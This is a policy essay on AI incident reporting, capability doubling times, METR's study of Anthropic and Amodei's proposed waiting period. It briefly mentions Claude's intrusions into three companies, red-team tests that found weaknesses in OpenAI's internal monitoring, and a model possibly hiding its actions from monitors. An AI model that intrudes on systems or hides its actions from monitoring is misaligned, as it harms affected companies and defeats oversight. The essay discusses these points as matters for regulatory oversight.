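California's duty to report incidents probably covered none of seven cases from 2026, which would make its capture rate 0%. The cases are the Hugging Face break-in, the German wiki, RubyGems, Claude's intrusions into three companies (counted as one case), the visa applications, the false tip and AISI's tests. The EU's rate depends on unresolved disputes about testing and the wiki. It was 43% (three of seven) if EU law covered the break-in, the wiki and Claude's intrusions, and 0% if it covered none of those three.

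GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. But outsiders can't see confidential reports, so they may underestimate the share of incidents reported to regulators. If Cal OES had received three valid reports about events unknown to the public, California's true rate would be three in ten.

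### Capability growth between filings

If a measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth between two filings is:

capability growth = 2^(interval between filings ÷ doubling time)

A measure that doubles every four months doubles three times between annual reviews, so it grows eightfold.

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of this kind. It is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model can complete with 50% probability. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. Its revised 2026 estimates put the doubling time since 2024 at 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold between annual reviews.

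Other figures from 2025 are similar. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite an increase from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, which implies a doubling time of 4.4 months or less.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% either way would put annual growth between 8-fold and 13-fold.

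The horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If a developer changed how it treated those failures between two quarterly reports, it could report a substantially longer horizon for a model that hadn't improved.

A task that takes ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Regulators can take a tenfold increase in the time horizon as a sign that models can do much longer tasks, but it doesn't mean the models are ten times as dangerous.

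Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the forecasts based on METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some support to both sides. Agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

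METR published a newer update on November 20. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the statement that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so the 3.6-month figure is best treated as a working estimate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public measurements leave out models that developers haven't released, but METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, included them. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

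According to passages quoted by thezvi, METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff numbers, code output, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR considered relevant.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

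The main public evidence of acceleration is a 1.9-fold increase in the growth rate of Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. This lower estimate may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

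METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's redactions make the public rely on METR's judgment much more than METR would like. But it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

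*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, gives reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. METR might be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen further and because the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. METR might be overestimating it because the index favors tasks with easily checked answers, or because Anthropic's progress was unusually slow at first.

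Public data also point to faster progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, but could not determine a precise growth rate. Progress has therefore probably sped up, but these data don't establish that it has exactly doubled.

### Which reporting intervals still suit that speed

The table applies the growth formula to the main regular filings. The 1.8-month column is illustrative because it assumes that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up also applies to time horizons, which METR did not establish.

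| Interval | Filing | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | 4 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | State summaries of internal use | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | EU Model Report updates | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | Framework reviews | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Small errors in estimating the speed-up greatly change the projected growth over a year. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as the tenfold-a-year trend, annual growth is about 20-fold, and if it is three times as fast, annual growth is 1,000-fold. A regulator shouldn't rely heavily on any of the larger numbers, but an annual review looks too slow under almost every assumption.

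A regulator can also use the formula to choose a reporting interval. If it wants a report before the measure more than doubles, the interval can't be longer than the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, quarterly summaries are frequent enough, but six-month updates are not. With a doubling time of 1.8 months, quarterly summaries would also be too infrequent.

This calculation assumes each report is up to date when it arrives. Anthropic's August risk report came out on August 14 but, as thezvi notes, covered events only up to July 15. If quarterly summaries were also 30 days old on arrival, a regulator could be relying on four-month-old evidence just before the next summary arrived. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the measure would have grown by a factor of 2.2 by then.

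Capability growth matters much less for incident reports because capabilities grow by about 2% in 72 hours and 10% in 15 days. The argument for faster reports therefore has to depend on how quickly harm can spread.

Reports required at each release automatically keep pace with releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026, the last on November 18. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted seven weeks for the four releases, and at that rate about seven models would appear between two quarterly summaries. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) dates the first release to mid-October, which shortens the period to about five weeks and raises the quarterly figure to about ten. Google probably couldn't sustain either rate all year. If the models meet California's definition, each needs a transparency report at release.

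The state laws have no equivalent trigger for internal models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, so one quarterly summary might have to cover two of them. The states could require a short notice whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable model internally, and keep the quarterly summary for a fuller assessment. Cal OES would then hear about each important model without receiving a full report every month.

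### What good scores can hide

A developer can file every report on time and still manage risk badly, because the requirements may be weak or the reports may contain poor evidence. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. These weaknesses would not affect the report's scores for coverage or lateness.

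A low incident count is just as ambiguous, since the developer may have missed most incidents. A regulator could find out by having testers stage harmless ones and counting how many the developer's monitoring catches:

estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ share of staged incidents detected

Suppose Company A finds 12 real incidents and detects 80% of the staged ones, while Company B finds three and detects 10%. Dividing the real incidents found by the detection rate gives an estimate of 15 incidents at Company A and 30 at Company B, so Company B probably had twice as many incidents despite reporting a quarter as many. The calculation assumes that staged incidents are about as easy to detect as real ones, which may not hold if a model hides what it does.

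METR describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several previously unknown weaknesses. An earlier METR exercise at Anthropic also found new weaknesses. Regulators could require such tests and ask for the results alongside the incident count.

Developers can also improve their scores without improving anything else. A company can raise its coverage by interpreting "substantially modified" narrowly, so that fewer reports are due. It can avoid lateness by sending a nearly empty report on the last day, or by switching its reports to Cal OES to a slower schedule that it considers reasonable. It can lower its average detection delay by searching less thoroughly for incidents, because the ones it misses aren't included in the average. It can make capability growth look slow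 by choosing benchmarks on which its models already score close to the maximum.

Regulators also have an incentive to choose measures that make them look good. For example, a state could raise its capture rate by requiring reports of thousands of trivial malfunctions, even if nobody read them. Checking a sample of filings for accuracy would be more useful, as would recording how often a filing led an official to ask a question or a developer to change a safeguard.

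### Faster reports and hastier rules

The argument for shorter deadlines is that a late report can describe a model the developer has already replaced. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl faced a similar problem with the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes the evidence for policymakers. After the first edition in January 2025, they decided that one annual report couldn't capture the pace of change and added a shorter update. In their article, they note that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of that year.

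Legislation is even slower. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect. If the time horizon grew tenfold a year, it would grow about 32-fold in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

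Hasty laws can entrench the wrong rules, which is the other side of the evidence dilemma that Singer and colleagues describe. For example, if a 2025 law had made Humanity's Last Exam the standard measure of danger, rapidly rising scores might soon have left regulators with a test that could no longer tell the best models apart.

But this is mainly an objection to setting standards early. A legislature can require more frequent reports without deciding which models are too dangerous to release, and a reporting interval is easier to change than a safety standard. The legislature could also let an agency adjust the interval, within limits, as the doubling time changes, which would reduce the risk of locking in a bad interval.

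Rushed reports are a more serious problem. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during its 11-week study, as it got more detailed information. It found no significant obstacle likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion. If METR had reported after two weeks, it might have given regulators a different answer, based on less evidence.

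More frequent reporting also takes more of officials' time. If ten developers each send one summary a quarter and an official needs two working days to check each, the checking takes 80 days a year. Monthly summaries would take 240 days, more than one person's working year, and much of the text might not change from month to month. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by about 21% a month, which could easily be smaller than the effect of a change in testing methods.

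The best compromise is probably to collect simple numbers often and detailed explanations less often. OpenAI already tracks some numbers and has reported that the median researcher's daily use of AI agents cost $2,400 in October, up 62% from September. It also argues that AI labs should be required to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development. A regulator could collect a few of these indicators each month, calculated the same way each time, and demand a full explanation if they changed sharply.

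### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation that would slow AI development, which reports alone don't do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposals, which would cover only frontier companies. One would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

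The aim is to keep people involved as AI does more of the research. Amodei distinguishes AI assistance from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks current AI can't do this but may be able to soon. The waiting period would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

How much they could learn depends on the length of the wait. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. Both would have fitted within a 90-day wait, but neither within a 60-day one. Reviewers could work faster if they started earlier and had better access. Another of Amodei's principles would make this possible by placing outside evaluators inside each company. METR published its wider study of Anthropic a week after its staff finished their work there.

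A 60-day wait could also end a month before the next quarterly summary was due, if a company finished training a model just after sending its last one to Cal OES. Amodei would partly solve this by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. To be useful, the assessment would have to reach the regulator before the wait began.

A 90-day wait could affect development considerably. If Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 finished training on July 31 and counted as much more capable than its predecessor, the wait would have kept it out of capability research until October 29. Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October, possibly before that date.

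Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter version. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

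Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and it decides what counts as safety work. The blog accepts that the company probably did delay something, because its registration statement had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A law could make the wait easier to check by requiring a dated notice when training ends and another when the developer starts using the model for capability research. The safety exemption would be harder to police, since a better tool for finding errors in code can help both safety and capability research.

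Critics disagree about whether the plan goes too far or not far enough. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, criticized Amodei for writing pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also fears that established companies would write rules that keep out competitors. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

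Amodei calls even the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that waited alone could lose its lead, which is a good reason to apply the rule to all developers.

The law would also need to define "much more capable", and Amodei doesn't propose specific capability thresholds. Suppose the wait applied only when a model scored at least twice as high as the one before it. A developer could train two new models, each scoring 1.5 times as high as the one before, and end up with a model that scores 2.25 times as high as the original without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.
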